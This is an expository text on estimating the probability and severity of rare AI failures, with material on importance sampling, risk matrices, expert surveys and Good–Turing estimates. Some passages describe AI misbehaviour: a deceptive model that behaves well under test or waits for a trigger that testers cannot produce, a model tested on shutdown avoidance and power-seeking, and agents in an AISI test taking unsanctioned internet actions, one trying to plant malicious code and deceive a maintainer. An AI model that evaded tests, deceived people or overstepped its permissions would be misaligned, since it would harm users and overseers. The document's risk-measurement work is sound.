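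Jones and colleagues also tested non-adversarial use. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and the log-normal forecasts by 0.12. When they averaged or otherwise combined answers across questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

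All these results assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Developers can get closer to this by testing on past usage or running a small trial release, but attackers change their methods and users find new uses for a model. The experiments also used far fewer queries than a real deployment, which can involve billions a day. Jones and colleagues think reaching that scale requires only slightly more extrapolation. That seems too optimistic to accept without a check, since the linear trend would have to continue over several more powers of ten.

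Extrapolation works best if the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. Flaw B might not fit this pattern. Suppose the payments agent sends $10 million whenever an invoice has a certain misprint in the amount, and never otherwise. If no invoice in the test had that misprint, they would all have an elicitation probability of zero for this failure, and the ten highest scores would not reveal it.

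### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In most of their experiments, Jones and his co-authors measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful advice in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. They used 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, without any wording designed to get around refusals. They put each request 10,000 times to five small open models and had another model judge the answers.

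| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When Olmo-3-7B had a single attempt at each request and always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to one request out of 313. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 56. These counts don't measure how often each request goes wrong, because a request that produced one harmful answer counts the same as a request that produced 5,000.

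The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was tried only a few times, but more after about 1,000 attempts per request. A company choosing between them based on a quick test might pick the one that does worse in heavy use.

Ten thousand attempts at 313 requests is more than three million answers per model. To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They take samples from an altered, unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the difference:

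estimate = (1/k) × Σ [t(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are k answers from the unsafe model, t(x) is the probability that the model under test would give answer x, u(x) is the probability that the unsafe model would give it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the model under test gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe model gives it once in ten. Each time the unsafe model gives the answer, it counts as 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth of a failure. The answer should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate for the model under test. With 500 samples from the model under test, the answer would have a 95% chance of never appearing.

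The corrected estimate is right on average with any unsafe model that has some chance of giving every answer the tested model could give. In the experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method is weakest for harmful answers that the unsafe model gives much less often than the tested model does. If the tested model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe model gives it once in a million, a run of 500 samples will almost certainly miss it. In the rare run that includes it, the answer counts as 100 failures. The average over many runs is still correct, but nearly every run gives too low an estimate, as also happens with heavy-tailed losses.

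The smallest estimates are also hard to check. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 attempts are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and the published comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For one request, the method puts Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at about five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) raises the separate concern that Angell and colleagues' construction needs examples of the failure, and instead trains a sampling model without them.

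Rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, even when the meaning stays the same. Angell and colleagues found this when they had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without adding tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewrite.

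Failure probabilities can be as unequal as losses, so an estimate of reach probability can depend heavily on which wordings of a question are tested. If 24 wordings each had a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, a 25th had a 19% chance, and people used all 25 equally often, the average would be 0.76%, nearly all of it from the 25th wording. A tester who tried only one wording would most likely get an estimate about 7,600 times too low.

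Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so a typical request in the 70% had about seven rewrites of the same question in the 30%. This made the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to questions nobody has thought of.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most companies that rent a model don't have. The experiments covered single questions to models that answer without reasoning first. An agent that takes hundreds of steps could fail in ways that such tests don't cover.

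### Estimating without a failing example

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of failure without needing examples of failure, by analysing how the network computes its outputs. In its simplest illustration, a detector flags an action only if 20 internal quantities are all too large. If analysis shows that each is too large in 1 in 100 cases, and that they vary independently, the probability of a flagged action is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

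The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that the 20 quantities are independent. If a single underlying cause made them all large together, the probability would be one in 100. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how such an error could arise in a method that models a network one layer at a time. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks whether the answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't record where the first answer came from treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at one half.

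The organisation considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to explain the problem. It admits in the same document that "in experiments so far we have not surpassed baselines based on importance sampling". Accurate estimates are probably infeasible for arbitrary networks, so the organisation hopes for estimates good enough to detect a system that would deliberately cause harm.

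A deceptive system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. It would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, and even if testers never caught such a mistake, a good estimate would give it a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest system. But the system might instead wait for a signal that it expects in real use and testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. An estimate based on the testers' inputs would then miss the danger completely.

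Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small language models that always pick the most likely next word. One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that lead to the rare output. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores for possible outputs and extrapolated to the rare one. Importance sampling did better, and both did better than ordinary random testing. The result supports the organisation's admission, though only for small models and precisely specified inputs.

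*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the internal values, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve, all without running any input through the network. For networks with four hidden layers, it beat ordinary sampling over computing budgets spanning seven powers of ten, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

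That is encouraging because ordinary testing fails on rare events. But the networks in the main results were untrained, and their inputs followed a bell curve. A deployed language model has learned a lot of structure and receives human text. The main comparison was also with ordinary sampling, so it does not show that the approach beats importance sampling on language models.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to language models and Wu and Hilton's benchmark with a method that searches the model's internal values instead of its inputs. It also scores the estimates with a different rule, which can handle an estimate of exactly zero and can penalize errors in one direction more than in the other. A safety team needs both features because an estimate of zero for flaw B would be a far worse mistake than an estimate ten times too high.

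### Harm as yes or no

These methods all reduce harm to a yes or a no. Jones and his co-authors ask whether an output shows the behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center's detector either flags an action or doesn't. The judge that Angell and his co-authors use for harmful requests gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, but they count 0.75 and above as harmful and the rest as harmless. The Good–Turing estimate can be weighted by severity, but its basic form counts all failures equally, whether the AI misreads a date or loses someone a fortune.

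The natural yes-or-no question for the payments agent is whether a payment was wrong. Repairing flaw B matters most, but it lowers the probability of a wrong payment by only about one part in a thousand, which is too small a change to detect even with an estimate accurate to within 1%.

Evaluators can avoid this by asking a narrower question, such as whether the agent wrongly sent more than $1 million. That isolates flaw B, and they can repeat the estimate at other levels of harm. But failures usually become rarer as the threshold rises, so evaluators have fewer examples to learn from and must extrapolate further. As a result, the probabilities that matter most to the expected loss also tend to be the least certain.

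## Assigning a severity to each kind of failure

Evaluators can use a threshold such as $1 million to isolate the worst failures, but to calculate an expected loss they need an amount for each kind of failure. They could score a mistaken payment at the sum sent, though the actual loss is smaller or zero if a reviewer stops the payment or the bank recalls it. A wrong diagnosis or a leaked medical record has no obvious dollar amount. Evaluators therefore have to decide which events count as harm, what unit to measure them in, and whether to score what happened or what could have happened.

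### From failure to harm to amount

Srivastava's split of expected loss into failure, harm and size comes from an earlier paper. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write it as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(…) is a probability, E[…] is an average, and the vertical bar means "given". F is a failure, H is harm, S is the size of the harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that harm never happens without a failure and that there is no loss without harm. The expected loss is then the probability of harm times its average size, and the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure does harm.

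The level of automation, A, is the highest of three scores: how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they notice its mistakes. If a person approves every payment (0.5) but mistakes take weeks to notice (say 0.9), A is 0.9. Srivastava and Sah use the highest score because a single weak point can be enough to let a failure through.

They also assume that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. They admit this can be wrong, for example if a highly automated system handles more decisions and so meets unusual cases more often. Srivastava's later framework, R-BED, drops the assumption and estimates all three terms for one configuration of the system.

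The middle term is often the easiest to measure. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failed output takes effect. A company can slip 200 mistaken payments into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 20, the estimate is 10%.

The last term is easier to get wrong, because it is the average size of the harms that get past the controls, which can differ greatly from the average size of all failures. In a million uses, the payments agent makes about 1,000 mistaken payments of $100 and one of $10 million. Suppose reviewers catch 900 of the small ones and miss the large one. They have caught 90% of the mistakes, but the 101 that get through cost $10.01 million, or about $99,000 each on average. The average across all the mistakes, including those caught, is only about $10,000. An analyst who used that average would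 put the expected loss at about $1 per use instead of $10.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They set A at 0.9 and use the same number for the chance that a failure does harm. They estimate the largest possible loss at $500 million. They then divide $440 million by 0.9 × $500 million and take the result, about 0.98, as the probability that the update would fail.

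This calculation doesn't work, because $440 million is what the firm lost on one day, not an expected loss. The firm would have lost the same amount that day even if such updates failed only once in a thousand times, so we can learn a good deal about severity from one disaster but very little about how often to expect another.

The case better shows how severity depends on time. The firm lost nearly $10 million a minute on average. If the losses built up evenly, halting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. The failure would still have done harm, so the chance of harm would be unchanged, but the loss would have been about a ninth as large. When damage builds up over time, faster detection reduces severity, and an analyst who also lowers the chance of harm because of it will count the same benefit twice.

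### Exposed, affected and harmed decisions

An average severity also needs a denominator. Srivastava separates five quantities that people tend to run together. Suppose a company pays 100,000 invoices a month and the payments agent prepares 60,000 of them:

| R-BED category | Meaning | Invented monthly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total business exposure | Everything the activity puts at risk, with or without AI | 100,000 invoices worth $50 million |
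| AI-influenced exposure | Decisions that the system's output influenced | 60,000 invoices |
| Affected decisions | Decisions touched by a failure | 60 invoices |
| Harmed decisions | Decisions where the failure did harm | 10 invoices, costing $4,000 |
| Incremental loss | The loss with AI minus the loss without it | $1,000 |

The average severity is $400 per harmed decision. Multiplying that by the 60 affected decisions would give an estimated loss of $24,000, which is six times too high. The $50 million is the monthly value of the process the agent works in, not an estimate of loss, although readers could easily mistake it for one.

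The incremental loss in the table assumes that the clerks who used to prepare these invoices would have lost $3,000 on them. If they would have lost $5,000, the incremental loss would be negative. The incremental loss is the right figure for deciding whether to use the agent, but an insurer who pays for the agent's mistakes needs the full $4,000. Comparing the agent with the clerks is hardest for rare losses, because a few years of the clerks' records are about as unlikely as the agent's tests to contain a $10 million mistake.

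### A survey with five levels of severity

Calculating expected loss requires a ratio scale, such as dollars, where twice the number means twice the harm. Often nobody has such figures, so people use ordinal scores, which only rank harms.

A survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland shows both the appeal of ordinal levels and the difficulty of using them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

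For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Detailed descriptions of each level covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. Some laws on advanced AI set far lower thresholds for catastrophic harm.

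If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity when the levels are numbered from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
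| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts also considered a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Their average severity ratings fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, but they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave five risks more than 10%. Their estimate for competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) fell by ten percentage points, to 7%.

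These probabilities deserve caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own specialities, which may be the risks that worry them most. The paper also cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though these were for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

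The survey is also about risks to the whole world, so nobody should copy 21.5% into an estimate for a single product. A company could more reasonably borrow the method of spreading 100 points across levels, because it lets experts express a small chance of something terrible. That information can disappear when the answers become an average. False information scores only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower. (The margins of error for the two chances overlap slightly, so the true difference may be smaller.)

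### The same score with different expected harm

An example on the survey's own dashboard shows how much an average can leave out. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with a risk, here called X, that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Its average score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

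This treats catastrophic harm as five times as bad as negligible harm. Suppose instead that each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so that the levels count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The expected harm is then

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 683.2

The 5% chance of catastrophe contributes 500 of those units, or 73% of the total. In the average score, it contributes only 10%.

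Risk Y has a 10% chance of negligible harm, 35% of minor, 45% of substantial and 10% of severe, with no chance of catastrophic harm. Its average score is also 2.55, but its expected harm is 148.6 units, while X's is about 4.6 times as large. The dashboard's other measure, the chance of substantial or worse harm, makes Y look worse than X, at 55% compared with 50%. A risk certain to cause substantial harm and nothing worse would score 3.00 but have an expected harm of only 100 units.

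The comparison between X and Y depends on how far apart the levels are:

| Each level is worse than the last by a factor of | Share of X's expected harm from catastrophe | X's expected harm divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 73% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 97% | 49 |

A factor of ten between severity levels is a cautious choice for this survey. In financial terms, substantial harm starts at $1 million, severe harm at $100 million and catastrophic harm at $100 billion, so the upper steps are factors of 100 and 1,000.

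Replacing each level with a typical dollar amount would help, but the top level has no natural typical amount. Catastrophic losses in the survey range from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, so the choice of a typical value can change the expected harm about a hundredfold. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where severe losses end, and $100 billion, where catastrophic losses begin. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year.

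Srivastava recommends avoiding the problem by reporting the chance of reaching a given level or worse, instead of averaging ordinal levels. X has a 20% chance of severe or worse harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe, while Y has 10% and zero, so the two no longer look alike. The dashboard can do something close to this, since MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts risks by their catastrophic share by default.

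### Arithmetic on ranks

Many organisations use risk matrices, tables that combine ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give identical ratings to very different risks. If the frequent hazards tend to be mild and the rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

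The payments agent has that pattern. Suppose a team rates flaw A 4 out of 5 for frequency and 2 for severity, and flaw B 1 for frequency and 5 for severity. Multiplying the ratings gives 8 for flaw A and 5 for flaw B, so the team repairs flaw A first, although flaw B has 100 times the expected loss.

Failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a design, has the same difficulty. Engineers score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. A failure with scores of 10, 1 and 4 gets 40, and so does one with scores of 2, 5 and 4, even if the first would kill someone and the second would only cause annoyance. Critics object that the scores are only ranks, and that their product has no clear meaning if nobody knows whether an 8 is twice as bad as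 a 4.

Rough scores can be added if each step means a factor of ten in both probability and severity. The scores are then exponents, and their sum is the exponent of the expected loss. Flaw A has a probability of 10⁻³ and a severity of $10², so its expected loss is $10⁻¹, or ten cents. Flaw B has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a severity of $10⁷, so its expected loss is $10. The team needs only the nearest power of ten for each number to rank the two flaws correctly.

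Averaging even these scores across possible outcomes can understate expected harm. On the tenfold scale, risk X's average score of 2.55 corresponds to about 35 units of harm, but its expected harm is 683, nearly 20 times as much. Averaging exponents gives the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary mean.

### Using rough scores to sort

People who use ordinal scores can reply that more exact numbers are often made up. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is highly critical of matrices but acknowledges that they are simple to use and that people favour them when they have little or no data. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for using ranks in AI. They cite a report that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, often give the same incident different severities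 because the facts are incomplete. If raters can't agree on a number but can agree that one harm is worse than another, recording only the order seems more honest.

AI Harmonics is a method that uses such data to rank types of harm by how concentrated their severity ratings are. It measures concentration with a variation of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Vei and colleagues found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated in the incidents they studied, and they recommend dealing with these first. They report that the order of the categories stayed the same when they changed the number of annotations.

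One incident can do several kinds of harm, so *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the Lorenz curve to several ratings at once. A Lorenz curve shows what share of a total belongs to the smallest 10%, 20% and so on of the cases, and a Lorenz zonoid is the equivalent shape in more dimensions. The paper applies this method to 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten areas, which makes 44,940 ratings. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated.

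But concentration is different from severity. The simpler of the study's two indices measures how unevenly the values are distributed, not how much harm a category did. It divides every difference by the average, so it would stay the same if every value were a thousand times larger. Giudici and colleagues are rightly cautious, saying only that these categories may deserve a closer look.

Only 314 of the 1,498 incidents fall under safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, while 567 involve malicious actors. MIT's *Incident view* says a language model produced the ratings from submitted reports, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls the project a proof of concept. Harms that nobody noticed or reported are missing, so the average severity in such a collection isn't a good estimate of E[S | H] for a particular system.

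Rough scores seem good enough for deciding which failures to estimate properly. Sorting by severity alone is safer at this stage, because multiplying severity and likelihood scores can push a rare but ruinous flaw far down the list. A team with 300 known flaws might pick out the 20 that could cost more than $1 million, then estimate the probability and dollar cost of each.

### Ten runs, nineteen actions and one serious attempt

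In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that some agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test. AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet (*Incident Report*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

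Even the number of incidents depends on what is counted as one incident. AISI lists 19 actions but says they were not separate incidents, since most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent. The AI Incident Database records the whole affair as a single incident on its *Supply chains* page.

The rate depends on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. These figures aren't reach probabilities for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

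AISI assessed each action's potential for harm, but its public summary gives no numerical weights. To see what weights would do, suppose that nine of the ten runs had a potential harm of 1 unit each and the worst had 1,000:

| Measure | As reported | If the worst run had gone as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 | 9 |
| Share of all runs | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Potential harm, with invented weights | 1,009 | 9 |
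| Real-world harm identified | None | None |

Preventing the worst run would have reduced the count and the rate by a tenth, and the potential harm by 99%. The weight of 1,000 is invented, but even with a weight of 10, the worst run would account for more than half of the total potential harm. Whether to use potential harm at all is a separate decision that doesn't depend on the weights, since the total for actual harm is zero in both columns.

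### Harms with no agreed price

Adding up different kinds of harm requires exchange rates between them, and people disagree about those rates for moral as well as factual reasons. A scale that lists several kinds of harm at each level can imply exchange rates that nobody chose. In the MIT survey, substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Catastrophic harm began at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death.

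The researchers did not intend these levels to be converted into amounts. They say that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Anyone who does convert the levels will inherit this inconsistency. Two experts could also give the same answer while imagining harms of very different sizes, if one thought mainly of money and the other mainly of deaths.

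A scale can also leave out some victims. The survey's ten areas of harm didn't directly include harm to animals or AI systems. The survey did ask about the welfare of AI systems, but the experts found the question hard to answer on a scale made for people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues warn that the resulting low ratings don't mean the experts judged the issue unimportant.

Srivastava refuses to convert non-monetary harms into prices to add them to financial ones. R-BED records twelve categories of consequence separately, including physical safety, privacy, dignity and discrimination, and some harms can be prohibited outright, whatever the business benefit. This avoids false precision, but trade-offs between harms remain. If a hospital has a flaw that leaks records and another that delays treatment, and can afford to fix only one, its choice will imply a rate of exchange between the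 two harms.

It makes sense to total deaths, dollars and privacy breaches separately for as long as possible. If a decision requires a single number, the analyst should publish the exchange rates used to convert these harms to a common unit, and repeat the calculation with rates ten times higher and ten times lower. If the same flaw comes out worst each time, disagreement about the rates doesn't affect the decision. If the ranking changes, the people responsible for the decision need to make the value judgement themselves, because more testing won't settle it.

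### Near misses and potential harm

If a company scores only the harm that happened, the attempt to plant malicious code counts as zero, the same as a run in which the agent behaved perfectly. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. With a less careful maintainer, the same behaviour might have harmed many users of the project. Scoring actual harm is appropriate for compensating victims, but for predicting future losses it gives too much weight to luck.

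Scoring every failure by its worst imaginable result would give nearly all of them the top severity, so the scores would no longer help anyone prioritize. For example, almost any agent that can send email could contribute to a disaster through some chain of events.

The formula at the start of this section gives an answer between these two. A near miss is a failure that a control stopped, so it counts toward P(F) and also gives some evidence about P(H | F, A). Its severity is the harm that would have followed if the control had failed. Suppose a piece of malicious code would cost users $50 million if accepted, and maintainers refuse 99 out of 100 such submissions. Each submission then has an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000. If maintainers refuse only 9 out of 10, the expected loss is $5 million. We can't tell from one refusal which rate is closer to the truth.

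Analysts can easily count a control twice. Suppose a team lowers the severity of an attempt from $50 million to $500,000 because maintainers usually refuse. If the team then multiplies by the 1% chance of acceptance, the result is $5,000, which is a hundred times too low. Srivastava's rule guards against this error. R-BED classifies a consequence by what could happen without any controls, so a strong control lowers the remaining risk but not the classification.

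Incident logs should therefore record separately the harm that occurred, the control that stopped anything worse, and the harm that would have followed without it. Estimating that potential harm always involves some judgement, but reviewers can limit it by asking what would have happened if that one control had failed and everything else had stayed the same. For example, if a clerk happens to notice a $10 million transfer by the payments agent before it leaves, reviewers should record no loss, the clerk's chance observation as the control, and a potential loss of $10 million.

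## Combining probability and severity in one estimate

If developers decide not to fix a flaw that testers have found, they can multiply its estimated reach probability by its severity and add the result to the expected loss. Flaws that testing has missed are harder to include, because nobody knows their reach probability or severity. Developers can still estimate the total loss these flaws will cause by weighting the Good–Turing estimate by severity. The weighted estimate is right on average, but when harm is heavy-tailed, nearly every test campaign can produce a figure that is far too low.

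### The expected loss left after testing

Suppose testers run a system n times on inputs drawn from real use, and developers repair every flaw that causes a failure. Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods under the same assumption. As with the missing mass, a flaw escapes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A flaw that escapes adds s × p to the expected loss per use, so summing over all the flaws gives

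expected loss left after n tests = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The formula gives an average over all the test campaigns that might have happened, because the flaws a campaign finds depend on chance. It assumes that the tests are independent and that repairs work without creating new flaws. The sum includes the full s × p for each flaw that developers find and accept.

After n passed tests, a flaw of severity s contributes most if its reach probability is about 1/n, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory. Its contribution is then about s/(e × n). After 10,000 passed tests, a $1,000 flaw can contribute at most 3.7 cents per use, but a $1 billion flaw can still contribute up to $37,000.

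### Weighting the failures seen once

The natural estimate of this sum uses the flaws that testing has shown exactly once:

estimate = (total severity of the flaws seen exactly once) / n

If every severity is 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

The estimate works because each of the n tests can be treated as a new test run after the other n − 1. It reveals a new flaw only if none of the others triggered that flaw. If we set aside each test in turn and average the severity of the newly revealed flaws over all n tests, we get exactly the estimate above. On average, the estimate therefore equals the expected loss left after n − 1 tests. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives the unweighted version of this result.

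Multiplying each term of the Good–Turing algebra by s gives the same result. Each flaw contributes s × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average, which is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If no flaw has a reach probability above one in 1,000, the estimate is at most about 0.1% too high on average.

This derivation is elementary, and ecologists have published the same algebra for a different purpose. *Rarefaction and extrapolation of phylogenetic diversity* (Chao, Chiu and colleagues, 2014) measures how much evolutionary history a survey of species has missed, weighting each branch of the evolutionary tree by its length where a risk analyst would use severity. *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* (Chao, Chiu and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a weighted version of the Good–Turing formula.

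The 2014 paper includes a survey of 307 birds from 38 species at a site in an Australian national park. The branches represented by a single bird had a total length of 222 million years. Dividing that by 307 gives an estimate of the new history the next bird would add, on average about 0.7 million years. No bird could add more than 82.9 million years, the age of the tree's root, so one missed species can't make the estimate wildly wrong. The harm from a missed flaw in an AI system has no such limit unless someone can name a largest possible loss.

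In *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) want to find the rare events that could bring down a power grid, so they count only "interesting" items. This amounts to giving each item a weight of 0 or 1. They prove that the resulting estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average. The same steps work when the weights are severities.

### An example with 101 flaws

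An invented example shows what can go wrong. An AI system has 100 common flaws, each with a reach probability of one in 10,000 and a severity of $1,000. It also has one rare flaw, with a reach probability of one in 10 million and a severity of $1 billion. Testers run the system 10,000 times, and developers repair every flaw the testers find.

| | 100 common flaws | Rare flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
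| Expected loss per use before testing | $10.00 | $100.00 | $110.00 |
| Average number of flaws left | 36.8 | 0.999 | 37.8 |
| Missing mass | 0.37% | 0.00001% | 0.37% |
| Expected loss per use after testing | $3.68 | $99.90 | $103.58 |

After testing, the rare flaw makes up less than 0.003% of the missing mass but 96% of the expected loss. Testing has cut the failure rate by 63% and the expected loss by only 6%.

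In about 999 campaigns out of 1,000, the rare flaw never appears. Around 37 of the common flaws appear exactly once, so the estimate is 37 × $1,000 / 10,000, or about $4 per use. In the remaining campaign, the rare flaw appears once and adds $1 billion / 10,000, which raises the estimate to about $100,000. The average over all campaigns is $103.58, which agrees with the formula to within 0.05 cents.

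No single campaign gives an estimate near $104, though. In the 999 campaigns that miss the rare flaw, the remaining loss is about $104 and the estimate is 28 times too low. In the one campaign that finds it, developers repair the flaw, so the remaining loss is about $4 and the estimate of $100,000 is about 27,000 times too high. The errors cancel out over a thousand campaigns, but a company runs one campaign and bases its decision on that result.

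The testers also can't tell from the results that anything is missing. Every failure they see costs $1,000, and the estimate would usually vary by chance only between about $2.70 and $4.60. A careful analyst might therefore report a narrow margin of error that excludes the true figure. To reduce the typical error to 20%, the company would have to average the results of about 23,000 such campaigns, or 230 million tests.

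The problem is that one flaw accounts for most of the expected loss. Suppose we replace the $1 billion flaw with 10,000 flaws, each as rare as the original but costing $100,000. Together they still add $100 to the expected loss per use. But a typical campaign would reveal about ten of them, once each, and each would add $10 to the estimate. Their total contribution would be $100, give or take about $30, which is accurate enough for most decisions.

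A heavy tail can therefore help or hurt the estimate, depending on whether it is in probability or severity. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) concludes that the probabilities of rare events can be estimated only if they have a heavy tail, meaning that they fall off slowly, which also favours the Good–Turing estimate. A heavy tail in severity makes estimation harder, because the loss can depend on a single kind of failure that almost never appears in tests.

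### Using more of the test data

Using the flaws that appeared twice doesn't solve the problem either. The 2014 paper by Chao and colleagues uses the items seen once and twice to calculate a lower bound on the total weight of everything unseen. With severities as weights, the lower bound for the unseen flaws in a typical campaign from the example is about $37,000. This bound is correct but far below the actual total of just over $1 billion.

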